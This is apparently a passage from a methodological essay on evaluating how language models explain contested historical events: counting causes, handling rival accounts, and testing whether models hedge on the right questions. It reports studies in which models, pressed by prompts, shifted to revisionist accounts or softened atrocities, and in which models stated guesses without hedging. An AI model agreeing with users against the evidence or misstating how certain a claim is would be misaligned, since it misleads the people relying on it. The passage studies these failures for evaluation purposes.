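Suppose the coders give house-price beliefs a weight of 0.40, because the answer calls the bubble the main cause. They give foreign savings, rating failures and the loss of overnight funding 0.15 each, underestimated risk 0.10 and computerised trading 0.05. With the survey's 12 factors as the reference list, the scores are:

| Measure | Working | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct causes | 8 claims − 1 duplicate − 1 denial | 6 |
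| Unexplained causes | Foreign savings, rating failures, computerised trading | 3 |
| Coverage | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Expert support | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Effective number of causes | 1 ÷ 0.24 | 4.2 |

Several of these depend on judgment. "When house prices fell" contains no causal word, so a strict coder might treat the loss of overnight funding as unexplained and count four unexplained causes instead of three. An automated scorer could easily do the same. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that models of that period, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, generally did better when the text used explicit causal words.

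A scorer that misread the denial would count seven causes. If it also matched the Community Reinvestment Act to government support for mortgages, coverage would rise to 50%.

Computerised trading appears in neither the survey nor the dissenters' ten causes, so the table lists it as unsupported. An expert should check it before anyone calls it an error, because Portes's additions show that a reference list can omit causes that an expert considers important.

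The coverage score also treats all omissions equally. The answer never mentions flawed regulation, the factor the economists rated highest, but this lowers the score no more than leaving out fair-value accounting, which they rated lowest. Saklad and colleagues addressed this in their own benchmark by weighting core causes more heavily than peripheral ones. For the 2008 crisis, the economists' average ratings could provide the weights.

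### A complete list that explains very little

If a model only copied out the survey's 12 factors as bullet points, its answer would have 12 distinct causes, 100% coverage, 100% expert support and, with equal weights, 12 effective causes. It would beat the answer above on all four measures, but it would not explain any of the causes or how they worked together.

The dissenters, Hennessey and colleagues, link their ten causes more closely into a story. Cheap capital from abroad helped inflate credit and housing bubbles, which encouraged risky mortgages. Failures in rating and packaging turned those mortgages into toxic securities. Banks had bet heavily on housing with too little capital to absorb the losses. When the losses came, several large firms failed or nearly failed within weeks, and a panic followed. The dissenters accused the majority's report of being "more an account of bad events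 than a focused explanation", though they also rejected single-cause accounts as incomplete.

An evaluator can measure part of this difference by counting how many causes the answer links to another cause. The count is five out of six in the invented answer and zero in the bullet list. Experts should also check the links, because a model can make up a link as easily as a cause.

Links between causes don't capture everything in a good explanation. José Scheinkman, another of the economists Chicago Booth quotes, wrote that inflated house prices would have collapsed anyway, but that the global consequences would have been much less severe if financial institutions had held less housing risk, or if regulators and rating agencies had done their jobs. He explains how the effect of one cause depended on others, without saying that any of them produced another. Coders should record such statements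 separately.

### Length and wording

A longer answer has room for more causes, so one model may give more causes than another just because it writes more. Length can also affect other features of answers. *Same question, different history* (2026), for example, accounts for length when it compares models' answers about disputed inventions.

Longer answers have room for more causes, so it is better to set the same word limits for every model, such as 50, 150 and 400 words, and compare answers within each limit. Some runs should have no limit, since that is how people usually ask. Dividing the number of causes by the number of words is a worse way to account for length. Suppose a 50-word answer names three causes and a 400-word answer names eight. The short one has six causes per 100 words and the long one has two, but that doesn't make the long one a simpler explanation. The extra words may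 describe evidence and mechanisms.

The wording of the question can also affect how many causes a model gives. "What was the cause of the 2008 crisis?" implies one cause, "What were the causes?" implies several, and "Why did the 2008 crisis happen?" leaves the number open. An evaluator should ask all three. If a model averages 1.3 causes for the singular question and 5.6 for the plural one, it clearly knows several causes and is mostly following the wording, so its answers to the neutral question are better evidence of its own tendency. If it averages 1.3 on all three, a preference for simplicity is a more plausible explanation, but the evaluator would still need a follow-up question to show that the model could name more.

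The instruction "Answer briefly" needs its own condition because it calls for fewer words without specifying how many causes to include. A model could comply by leaving out causes or by describing each one in fewer words. Comparing brief and unrestricted answers from the same model shows which it does.

Other instructions can also change the count. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), models wrote explanations of personal sensor data. Prompts that limited what the models could conclude reduced unsupported causal claims quite consistently, but reduced overconfident wording less consistently. If an evaluator tells a model to "stick to the evidence", a low count of causes might therefore reflect that instruction rather than the model's usual behaviour.

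Equal length limits make models comparable with each other, but the evaluator also needs expert texts of the same length to judge how many causes a good answer would contain. The FCIC fits five groups of causes into a 40-word sentence. In a 36-word comment on the survey, Luis Garicano names only three causes (rising house prices, broken financial engineering and lax capital requirements), but he also says that they interacted, which the FCIC sentence leaves out.

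Neither text is an ideal baseline. Garicano had just rated a dozen factors and had no reason to repeat them all, while the commission was introducing a long report. The fairest comparison would be to give several experts the same question and word limit as the model. Their answers shouldn't also go into the reference list, because that would raise their coverage scores automatically.

Expert texts would also help test one possible source of a simplicity preference. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) suggests that models have difficulty with history questions because historical writing favours single-cause stories and models learn this pattern from their training data. If historians and models named equally few causes at the same length, that would fit the suggestion, but it wouldn't show that the training data was responsible.

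### Why a scorer should not reward simplicity

Coding thousands of answers by hand is slow, so evaluators will want software to do most of it. Some existing tools are unsuitable because they score explanations for simplicity, even though that feature also makes them tempting to use.

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, built IBE-Eval, a method for scoring explanations. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 wrote an explanation for each answer. IBE-Eval then picked the answer whose explanation scored higher.

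IBE-Eval measured parsimony in two ways. "Proof depth" was the number of if-then rules a logic program needed to get from the question to the answer. "Concept drift" was the number of different nouns in the explanation that did not appear in the question or the answer. To measure uncertainty, a separate language model judged how confidently the explanation's assumptions and summary were worded. IBE-Eval also checked whether the logic was valid and how well each step followed, then combined all the scores using a regression fitted on a small set of examples.

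IBE-Eval picked the right answer up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations of wrong answers had on average 6% more proof depth and 10% more concept drift, as well as more hedging. So in these questions, simplicity and confidence were signs of a correct answer.

IBE-Eval can't test for a simplicity bias because it scores explanations higher for being simple. A model that always gave a single cause could do well even when the evidence pointed to four. If an evaluator used IBE-Eval to select the best answers and then found that they were simple, that result would have come from the scorer. IBE-Eval would also tend to give lower scores to answers that hedge about a contested event, where hedging may be right.

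Its two measures also don't count causes. A detailed account of how one tree disabled a power line could need many rules, while "trees and unaware operators" names two causes in a few words. The measures might still be useful for describing an explanation, as long as a lower number doesn't earn a better score.

### Can a model recognise a cause?

A neutral scorer still has to distinguish causes from other statements. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tested whether language models could judge if one statement explained another, using 3,008 pairs of statements from school questions. One pair states that the cerebellum controls movement and posture, and that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. Both statements are true, but neither explains the other.

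Liu and colleagues tested 21 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They scored each model with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When both statements were true, no model scored above 0.55. Larger models were better at recognising real explanations but often accepted false ones. The smallest Llama 3 model accepted 12% of the real explanations and rejected 87% of the false ones, while the largest accepted 85% and rejected 64%.

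The researchers conclude that models mistake similar wording for explanation. The false explanations that Qwen3-14B accepted had an average similarity of 0.580 to the statement they were meant to explain, compared with 0.547 for those it rejected. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation between pairs, which was 0.07 to 0.08. Real explanations were slightly more similar to the statements than false ones were overall (about 0.59 against 0.55), so similarity does provide weak evidence that an explanation is real. The results fit the researchers' conclusion but do not show that similarity is the main reason for the errors. Newer and larger models may do better.

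Even so, errors like these could distort a cause count. Qwen3-14B accepted 80% of real explanations and 24% of false ones. Suppose a scorer with the same error rates is applied to two answers that each give five causes, and the second answer also contains five background facts. On average, it would count 4.0 causes in the first answer and 5.2 in the second, even though both give five.

Scorers can also miss causes. Saklad and colleagues asked ten models to draw diagrams of the causal links in 292 academic papers. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.85 out of 1 for the validity of the links it drew, but only 0.31 for how many of the true links it captured. A scorer might not miss as large a share of the links in a chatbot's answer, because the papers averaged about 40,000 characters and 25 causes or effects each, some of which the text never mentioned.

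Saklad and colleagues also told the models how many causes and effects to find, because each paper could be described at many levels of detail. An evaluator counting the causes a model gives can't specify the number in advance without giving away the answer.

A better approach is to give the scorer the reference list. For each cause on it, the scorer reports whether the answer asserts, denies, attributes or omits it, and quotes the words that support its decision. It lists any other causes separately for a person to check. Some evidence suggests that models are good at this kind of work. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) found that several models matched average human coders when applying a fixed set of categories to interview transcripts, and it cites research suggesting that this is easier for models than finding themes themselves.

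Before using the scorer, the evaluator should test it on answers written to contain a known number of causes. One set could give the same five causes in 100 words, in 300 words with more detail about each, and in 300 words padded with background facts. Another set could add statements that some other factor was not a cause. The scorer should count five asserted causes every time. If it counts more in the padded version, it will make models that write long answers appear to favour complex explanations.

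## What goes wrong in answers about contested events

Listing the causes that experts propose suits the 2008 financial crisis because most of those causes can be true together, but that isn't so for every contested event. An answer that works for one kind of dispute can be wrong for another, and only some of these errors are related to simplicity.

| What people dispute | Example | Characteristic error |
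|---|---|---|
| How much each agreed cause mattered | The outbreak of the First World War | Dropping causes |
| Which of several rival accounts is true | The origin of COVID-19 | Presenting one rival as fact |
| Who deserves blame, or how a nation should remember its past | Michael the Brave's conquests of 1600 | Giving one side's account as the neutral one |

### Agreed causes, disputed weights

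Historians agree on most of the events that led to the First World War. In June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with a promise of German support, declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia mobilised, and alliances and war plans helped to turn a local war into a European one. Historians disagree mainly about how much each cause mattered. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on Germany's ambitions, while Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread responsibility across several governments.

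A model that answers "the war began because Princip shot the archduke" leaves out the causes that historians argue about. People might well pick out the shooting because it was the least expected cause, just as they might pick out the lightning that started a forest fire. The shooting is a fair answer if the user asked what triggered the war, but a poor one if the user asked why so many countries ended up fighting.

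"Many factors contributed" is true here but gives the user almost no information. A better short answer would name the shooting, the Austro-Hungarian and German decisions, Russia's mobilisation, and the alliances, then add that historians disagree about how much responsibility Germany bears.

### Rival accounts, only one of them true

The virus that causes COVID-19 reached its first human host in one of two main ways, either through natural contact with an infected animal or through a research-related incident in Wuhan. The second account doesn't require an engineered virus. Al Jazeera pointed out in *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (2026) that a natural virus that researchers had collected could also have escaped.

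Scientists who study the origin of COVID-19 mostly favour an animal origin. A panel of 27 experts convened by the World Health Organization reached that conclusion in June 2025, but WHO (2025) kept all hypotheses open. China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. TerraDaily reported that one panel member resigned that week and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report. In *COVID's origins* (Nature, 2026), 23 of the original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, and that nobody can yet be certain when, where and how the virus reached people.

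US intelligence agencies are more divided. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that favours the laboratory account, quotes a January 2025 memo in which the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy considered a research-related incident more likely, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council considered natural contact with an animal more likely. The CIA had low confidence in its assessment. In a declassified 2023 report, the U.S. Intelligence Community attributed the agencies' differences largely to how they weigh intelligence reporting, scientific publications and the gaps in both.

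NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes research showing that the earliest known COVID-19 cases clustered around a Wuhan market. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the research, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the clustering was a coincidence and the virus came from a laboratory. Supporters of the laboratory account reply that the analysis relied on incomplete data from the Chinese government.

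Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory leak would produce such a cluster 1 time in 10,000 if the case data were sound, but that there is a 5% chance the data are so incomplete that a leak would look like a market outbreak half the time. The chance of seeing the cluster after a leak is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 1 in 40. The cluster could still favour an animal origin, but far less strongly because of the doubt about the data.

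"Many factors contributed" would be wrong here. Someone might give an animal origin a 70% chance and a research incident 30%. Those are probabilities, not shares of responsibility, and the chance that both caused the first infection is close to zero. This person therefore has more reason to reject "both played a part" than either single explanation, even though it sounds like the most cautious answer. Putting the 70% and the 30% into the formula for the effective number of causes would give 1.7, although the infection had only one origin.

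A researcher who caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples would fit both accounts, so an evaluator writing test questions has to define the options. "Many factors contributed" may be right if the question is why the outbreak became a pandemic. Al Jazeera notes that, according to WHO, the market played an important part in spreading the virus, although WHO couldn't establish that the first human infection happened there.

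The typical error is to present one of several competing explanations as fact, and a model could learn this from official sources. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025), for example, presents a lab leak as "the true origins" of COVID-19 in its full title. A model could also tell users that scientists have proved an animal origin, although the WHO panel called the matter inconclusive.

Neither error is a simplicity bias, because each account gives one origin for the first infection. A model that states the wrong origin as settled fact is overconfident, but it still gives the right number of causes.

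### Accounts that assign blame

In 1600 Michael the Brave, the prince of Wallachia, brought Transylvania and Moldavia under his rule. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) asked models whether a national goal of uniting all Romanians motivated Michael. The question concerns causes, but the answer also bears on national memory because Romania and Hungary have long disputed Transylvania.

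A one-sided answer can sound neutral. "Michael united the Romanian lands" gives no motive, but it describes the three territories as parts of one nation. An answer that takes no side would be "Michael ruled all three principalities in 1600, and whether he wanted a national union is disputed."

Naming more causes doesn't necessarily make an answer less one-sided. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) includes China's 1979 offensive into Vietnam. Official Chinese accounts called it a "self-defensive counterattack" that punished Vietnam for border provocations and for its actions in Cambodia. A model that gave those two reasons as the causes of the war would still be presenting only one government's justification.

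Giving both sides equal space isn't always the remedy either, because national memory can keep a question politically contested after the evidence has settled it. The Antonescu regime, for example, was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania. A model that treated denial of this as a respectable alternative would be wrong, even if its answer sounded balanced.

The same event can raise more than one kind of dispute. The Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility for the losses of the First World War, so arguments about how much each cause of the war mattered were also arguments about blame. The evaluator should therefore classify each question by the kinds of dispute it raises, rather than classifying the event as a whole.

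### An audit of 500 disputed histories

Ortu and colleagues tested how models handle events that governments or political movements misrepresent. They chose 500 events from 45 countries and regions and summarised two versions of each, one based on mainstream scholarship and one "revisionist". A language model wrote 11 requests about each event, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post.

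Five mid-sized models answered all 5,500 prompts. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual or the revisionist version, and the majority decided. In a second round, the prompts pushed the models towards the revisionist version, for example by asking for a post that defended a country against "false accusations". The table gives the share of answers that failed.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts pushing for the revisionist version |
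|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

These models were far from the strongest available in 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

The judges also sorted the failures by type. When the prompts were neutral, each model endorsed the revisionist version outright in only 0.8% to 4.2% of its failures. Leaving out or softening the worst facts was much more common, accounting for about 55% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures and 44% of Mistral-7B's, or roughly 6% and 14% of all their answers to neutral prompts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict".

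The judges weren't counting causes, so what looks like a preference for leaving things out may not be one. They were instructed to ignore missing secondary details and, where the exact mechanism was in doubt, to accept any plausible scholarly view that didn't support the revisionist version or absolve the perpetrator. An answer that reduced five causes to one could therefore pass if it named the perpetrator and the harm, while one that gave all five could fail for using a euphemism.

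The format of the answer may also explain some failures. They were most common in social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least common in fact checks, textbook chapters and structured data records. Length can explain at most part of this difference. A 280-character post has little room for detail, but the speeches ran to 350–400 words. Speeches and museum labels also have a different purpose from fact checks, and models may have copied the usual tone of each.

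In the debate format, the user asked for one paragraph in favour of a disputed claim and one against. A model that wrote both without saying which was correct had followed the request, but the scale used to sort failures classified its answer as false balance.

Missing knowledge could also explain some of the omissions. Models failed on 38% of answers about 50 events in Guinea and 11% of answers about 75 events in Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that scarce English-language documentation may leave models with fewer reliable sources. A model trained on little text about Guinea would leave out information whether or not it had a tendency towards simple explanations.

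The jump in the last column of the table is easier to interpret. The models, events and formats stayed the same while the requests changed, so the obvious explanation is that the models were agreeing with the user. The result may not extend to plain questions, since a model that writes a partisan speech on request might still answer those accurately.

The scores also depend on the judge. One judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1 mini's neutral answers, while another failed 28% of the same answers. In a small check, the judges' majority verdict matched the majority of five human raters on 86% of 30 answers. But no professional historians helped write the two versions of each event, and any bias in those versions would affect every score.

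Chatbots can produce a similar result by misreading a source. Ortu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Makhortykh and others, which examined how chatbots handled Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. It suggested that chatbots could pick up a false claim from a reputable source that had mentioned it only to debunk it. A user who asked why the war began might then get a cause that the source had rejected, and this error would not depend on how many causes the answer gave.

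### Romanian history in four languages

Cocu and colleagues gave 13 models 14 statements about Romanian history in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. Each model responded to each statement in three ways:

- with "Yes" or "No" only
- with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree)
- with an essay of 450–500 words, which another model scored from 1 to 10 for how far it agreed with the statement

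The researchers ran the whole set four times at the same temperature. The models gave the same yes-or-no answer all four times in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. Even the 75% rate may reflect fairly stable answers, because a model that gave its usual answer 93% of the time, independently on each run, would give the same answer on all four runs only 75% of the time.

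The larger differences were between languages. Cocu and colleagues compared the answers in each language with the most common answer across all models and languages. Agreement with that answer was only 0.38 in Hungarian on whether Transylvania's population was predominantly Romanian in 1918. It was 0.31 in Russian on whether population, language and culture persisted after the Romans withdrew from Dacia, a province in what is now Romania. Agreement was nearly perfect in every language on the Antonescu regime's responsibility for crimes committed during the Holocaust.

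Answers in Russian were the most stable overall, but some were among the furthest from the consensus. An evaluator who tested only in Russian could mistake a consistent answer for a neutral one.

Models also changed sides between formats, sometimes saying "Yes" to a statement and then giving it a low number. The instructions to choose the closest option and not to answer "It depends" may partly explain this. One statement was that the Treaty of Trianon, which fixed Hungary's borders after the First World War, was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population. A model that would normally explain both views had to take a side, so an answer that changed from run to run could come from a balanced judgment as easily as from an unreliable one.

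The judging model gave each essay a single score, so the results show less about one-sided explanations than the essays could have. An essay that gave one reason and an essay that gave six might both score 8.

A preference for simplicity explains most of these results poorly. A model that favoured explanations with fewer causes should do so in every language, unless the translations differed in how many causes they suggested. The researchers attribute the differences between languages to the national narratives in each language's training data, which is plausible, but the wording of the translations could also have contributed.

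One statement comes close to testing whether a model prefers simple explanations. It blames many of the negative traits of modern Romanian society on the Phanariot period, when Greek-speaking princes governed Wallachia and Moldavia for the Ottoman Empire. A model that agreed might favour a single historical cause, but it might equally tend to agree with any statement it reads. A matching statement that blamed several periods would have helped to distinguish between these two possibilities.

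### A comparison that would isolate simplicity

Neither audit separates a preference for simple explanations from factual error, political slant, agreement with the user or dependence on language. An evaluator could do so by keeping the event and the sources the same and changing only how many causes the sources support.

An invented event works best because the model can't rely on memory. Suppose two fictional countries, Orland and Vesk, went to war in 1931. The model receives eight short documents that discuss four possible causes. Two of the causes are actions by Orland (a river toll and the arrest of a bishop), and two are actions by Vesk (troop movements and a halt to grain shipments).

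Each document has two versions of about the same length. In one version of the peace conference minutes, both governments agree that the war would not have happened without the toll, and in the other they agree that it would have happened anyway. The evaluator can choose versions that support one, two or all four causes without changing the number of documents or who wrote them. Every supported cause was necessary for the war, so none is minor enough to leave out of an answer.

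The model then answers "Why did the war begin?" in up to 150 words. The evaluator repeats this in new conversations, with the documents in different orders, and does the same for many other invented events. Two models might produce these averages:

| Causes the documents support | Model A names | Model B names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2, one from each country | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4, two from each country | 2.0 | 2.0 |

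Suppose two models mention the same number of causes in total, but Model A omits every cause about equally often, while Model B omits only the ones that make Orland look bad. Model A's answers fit a preference for simple explanations, and Model B's fit a slant in Orland's favour. An evaluator who only counted causes would treat the two models alike.

Further runs can check the other explanations, with one change at a time.

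| Change | Result that would point away from simplicity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Orland and Vesk with real countries, then swap them | The omitted causes follow one country's name | Political slant |
| Have the user say first that the toll caused the war | The model drops other causes that it used to name | Agreement with the user |
| Translate the question and documents | The omissions change with the language | Dependence on language, or a poor translation |
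| Ask directly whether each omitted cause contributed | The model denies a cause that the documents support | Factual error in reading the documents |

If Model A still named about two of the four causes in every version, but correctly confirmed the others when asked, a preference for simplicity would best explain the omissions. Asking it for a complete list would then show whether it had left causes out only to keep its answers short.

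This comparison suits events with several causes that can all be true. When accounts are rivals, like those of COVID-19's origin, only one can be right, so the evaluator would instead vary how strongly the documents support each account and check whether the model's certainty changes with that support.

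## Testing whether a model hedges on the right questions

When informed people dispute the cause of an event, a good answer mentions the dispute. An evaluator can test for this by counting how often a model hedges on contested questions and on settled ones, such as what destroyed Pompeii. With contested questions alone, a model could score 100% by adding "experts disagree" to every answer. The settled questions show how often it hedges without reason.

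Suppose two models each answer 100 contested questions and 100 settled ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions hedged | 80 | 60 |
| Settled questions hedged | 75 | 10 |
| Difference between the rates | 5 points | 50 points |
| Share of all hedges that fall on contested questions | 80 of 155 (52%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |

Model A hedges on more contested questions than model B, but it also hedges on nearly as many settled questions as contested ones. Only 52% of its hedges fall on contested questions, compared with the 50% expected from hedging at random, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about which claims are in dispute. When B hedges, readers have good reason to think the question is contested.

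The evaluator should still report both rates, because two models with the same difference can make different mistakes. B states 40 disputed claims as fact. A model that hedged on 95 contested questions and 45 settled ones would also have a 50-point difference, but it would cast doubt on 45 well-established claims.

If the questions come in matched pairs, the evaluator can also count the pairs in which the model hedged on only one question. Suppose model A hedged only on the contested question in 18 pairs and only on the settled one in 13. If its hedging were unrelated to whether a question was contested, a split at least that uneven would happen almost half the time. Model B's split might be 54 to 4, which would almost never happen by chance.

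### Choosing the pairs

The two questions in a pair should differ in whether the answer is disputed, and in as little else as possible. Otherwise a model might hedge on one of them because it is longer, more obscure or more politically sensitive.

| Contested | Settled |
|---|---|
| What caused the Bronze Age collapse? | What destroyed Pompeii? |
| What made the crisis of July 1914 end in a general war? | What set off the crisis of July 1914? |
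| Did electricity deregulation cause the 2003 blackout? | Did contact with trees disable power lines before the 2003 blackout? |

The Bronze Age collapse was the fall of several states around the eastern Mediterranean in about 1200 BC. Scholars have proposed drought, earthquakes, invasion and the breakdown of trade as causes, and disagree about how much each mattered.

The evaluator should use expert sources to classify every question as settled or contested before running the model, and keep a dated record. Otherwise, the evaluator might see the model hedge on a question and then decide that it was contested all along. One possible rule is to call a question settled if at least 95% of the experts in a survey or review give the same answer, and contested if at least a quarter of them support each of two conflicting answers. Questions in between are better left out of this test. The date matters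 because a question's status can change. The expert panel on the 2025 Iberian blackout published its findings in March 2026, so a model trained before then could have had a good reason to hedge.

A model might also hedge because it doesn't know the answer, even though experts do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of uncertainty by asking five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that left out what the question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Because they compared two forms of the same question, differences in difficulty between questions could not explain the results.

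The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong on 52% of incomplete questions and 39% of complete ones. They hedged in 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their wording therefore gave readers little warning that they were guessing.

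This result doesn't show how the models would handle disputes. A model can have detailed information about the Bronze Age collapse and still need to describe its causes as disputed. It can also have low confidence in a fact that no expert doubts. To keep gaps in knowledge from affecting the test, the evaluator should check in separate conversations that the model reliably gets the settled answer right, and drop the pairs where it doesn't.

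Some of the settled questions should be ones that the public still argues about, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. A model that hedges whenever a topic is controversial could do well on Pompeii but badly on vaccines. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) provides some evidence that models hold firm on settled science. It tested three models with sceptical users, and none moved towards false balance (treating a settled question as if it were open). Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when users were sceptical. If most models behave this way, they will do well on the settled half of the test, and most of the differences between them will come from the contested half.

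### Deciding what counts as a hedge

An answer can contain a hedge and still state the disputed claim as fact. "The collapse began around 1200 BC, though the date is uncertain, and invaders caused it" hedges the date but not the cause. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes earlier work, including a collection of texts called BioScope, in which annotators marked both the uncertain wording and the part of the sentence it applied to. Coders can likewise identify which claim each hedge limits.

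| Code | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on the disputed claim | "Drought was probably the main cause of the collapse." | Correct on a contested question. The same wording about a settled claim is an error |
| General disclaimer | "History is complex, and I may make mistakes." | Record it, but do not count it as a hedge |
| Report of rival accounts | "Some archaeologists stress drought, and others stress invasion." | Correct on a contested question |
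| False balance | "Some experts say the MMR vaccine causes autism, and others say it doesn't." | An error, used only for settled questions |

An answer can receive more than one code. If an answer to a settled question mentions a rejected account and says the evidence has ruled it out, coders should record a denial, not false balance.

Existing scoring instructions for judges (language models that grade other models' answers) make these distinctions differently. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a single scale from 1 to 5 for opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. This can measure how far a response weakens the argument it was asked to make, but a response could score 4 either for carefully reporting rival accounts or for adding many disclaimers. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) is closer to what this test needs, because its instructions rule out credit for "empty filler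 with no real limit on certainty".

Disclaimers matter most when a model adds them only to sensitive topics. If it added them equally often to both kinds of question, subtracting one rate from the other would cancel them out. Suppose a third model, C, has the same totals as B but uses disclaimers mainly on contested questions.

| | B, contested | B, settled | C, contested | C, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
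| Hedge on the claim itself | 30 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Rival accounts, or false balance if settled | 25 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| General disclaimer only | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

Without the disclaimers, B's rates are 55% and 5%, so the difference is still 50 points. C's rates are 10% and 5%, so its difference falls from 50 points to 5. C can detect a sensitive topic, but its answers rarely state what is in dispute.

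Coders need clear definitions and some practice. When two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues first coded how uncertain the answers sounded, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was only 0.50. They reread the definitions, coded the answers again and agreed on every one. Unlike the definitions above, Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" in a middle category with plain statements. By that standard, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Counting "likely" as a hedge would give a lower figure, so hedging rates from different studies are hard to compare.

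Raters can agree with each other without following the rules. Both raters marked many requests for missing information as wrong answers, although these counted as abstentions under the study's rules. The researchers later corrected 247 labels.

### An automated audit of hedging words

A cheaper method is to have a computer count words such as "might" and "perhaps". *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to find patterns in a model's behaviour without reporting any that were due only to chance. One of their five tasks was to find contested topics on which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, often answered without hedging.

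Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ran the search. Its instructions suggested areas such as nutrition, economics and history, and included sample questions such as "What was the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse?" Gemini proposed a topic and a type of claim, then put 20 questions about it to GPT-4o mini. A program marked each answer as unhedged if it contained no words from a list of hedging markers. A statistical test then checked whether the rate of unhedged answers was above 33%.

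The researchers' method, DISCO, converts the p-value from each round of questions into a score:

score = κ × p^(κ − 1)

The researchers fix κ in advance at a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.7. DISCO multiplies the scores from successive rounds, so three rounds that each have a p-value of 0.01 would give 125. It drops a topic if its running score falls below 0.99. It stops testing a topic once the score reaches 50 or the topic has had three rounds. It then reports the topics with the highest scores, using a cutoff meant to keep the expected share of false patterns to 10% or less.

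The researchers checked the reported patterns by having the same two models repeat each test with 100 new questions. The table gives averages per run for DISCO and three of the comparison methods.

| Method | Patterns reported | Patterns confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own behaviour | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Spreading questions evenly over fixed topics | 1.9 | 0 |
| An agent that kept a log of every answer | 7.5 | 6.2 |
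| DISCO | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The first row shows that asking the model where it was overconfident is an unreliable shortcut, since it mostly produced false leads. The last row shows that GPT-4o mini left out the listed words more than a third of the time on about a dozen topics per run. It doesn't show how often the model hedges on contested questions in general, because DISCO searched for topics where it failed to hedge.

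The 33% threshold is hard to defend as a standard of good behaviour. The justification in the instructions is that a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time, but that figure doesn't follow from the definition of calibration. If every question in a topic were contested, a good model would report the dispute every time, and leaving it out of even 20% of answers would be a problem. If half of the questions were settled, a good model might answer that half without a hedge, and the audit could report that as overconfidence.

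The second possibility is realistic because the searching model itself classifies topics as contested or settled. Another sample question is whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation. Whether that is contested depends on which experts one consults, and the instructions don't require the model to consult any. Repeating the test with 100 new questions doesn't help, because the same model classifies those too.

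The 33% threshold is more reasonable as a bar for reporting a pattern, because the researchers fixed it in advance and it is high enough to exclude trivial patterns. With 100 questions, about 42 answers would have to be unhedged for a pattern to pass the check. But the audit would usually miss a model that stated disputed claims as fact 30% of the time, so finding nothing would not show that a model hedges well. It would be better to compare the model's rate of unhedged answers on disputed questions with its rate on matched settled questions, or with the rate in expert answers of the same length to the same questions.

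The word counts have problems of their own. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) prints a list of this kind, designed for short explanations of moral choices. It includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any word that starts with "seem" or "appear". Applied to answers about the Bronze Age, the list would misclassify both of these sentences:

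- "Historians disagree about the cause, and no explanation has won general acceptance" contains none of the words, so it would count as unhedged.
- "Invaders known as the Sea Peoples, who appear in Egyptian inscriptions, caused the collapse" contains "appear", so it would count as hedged.

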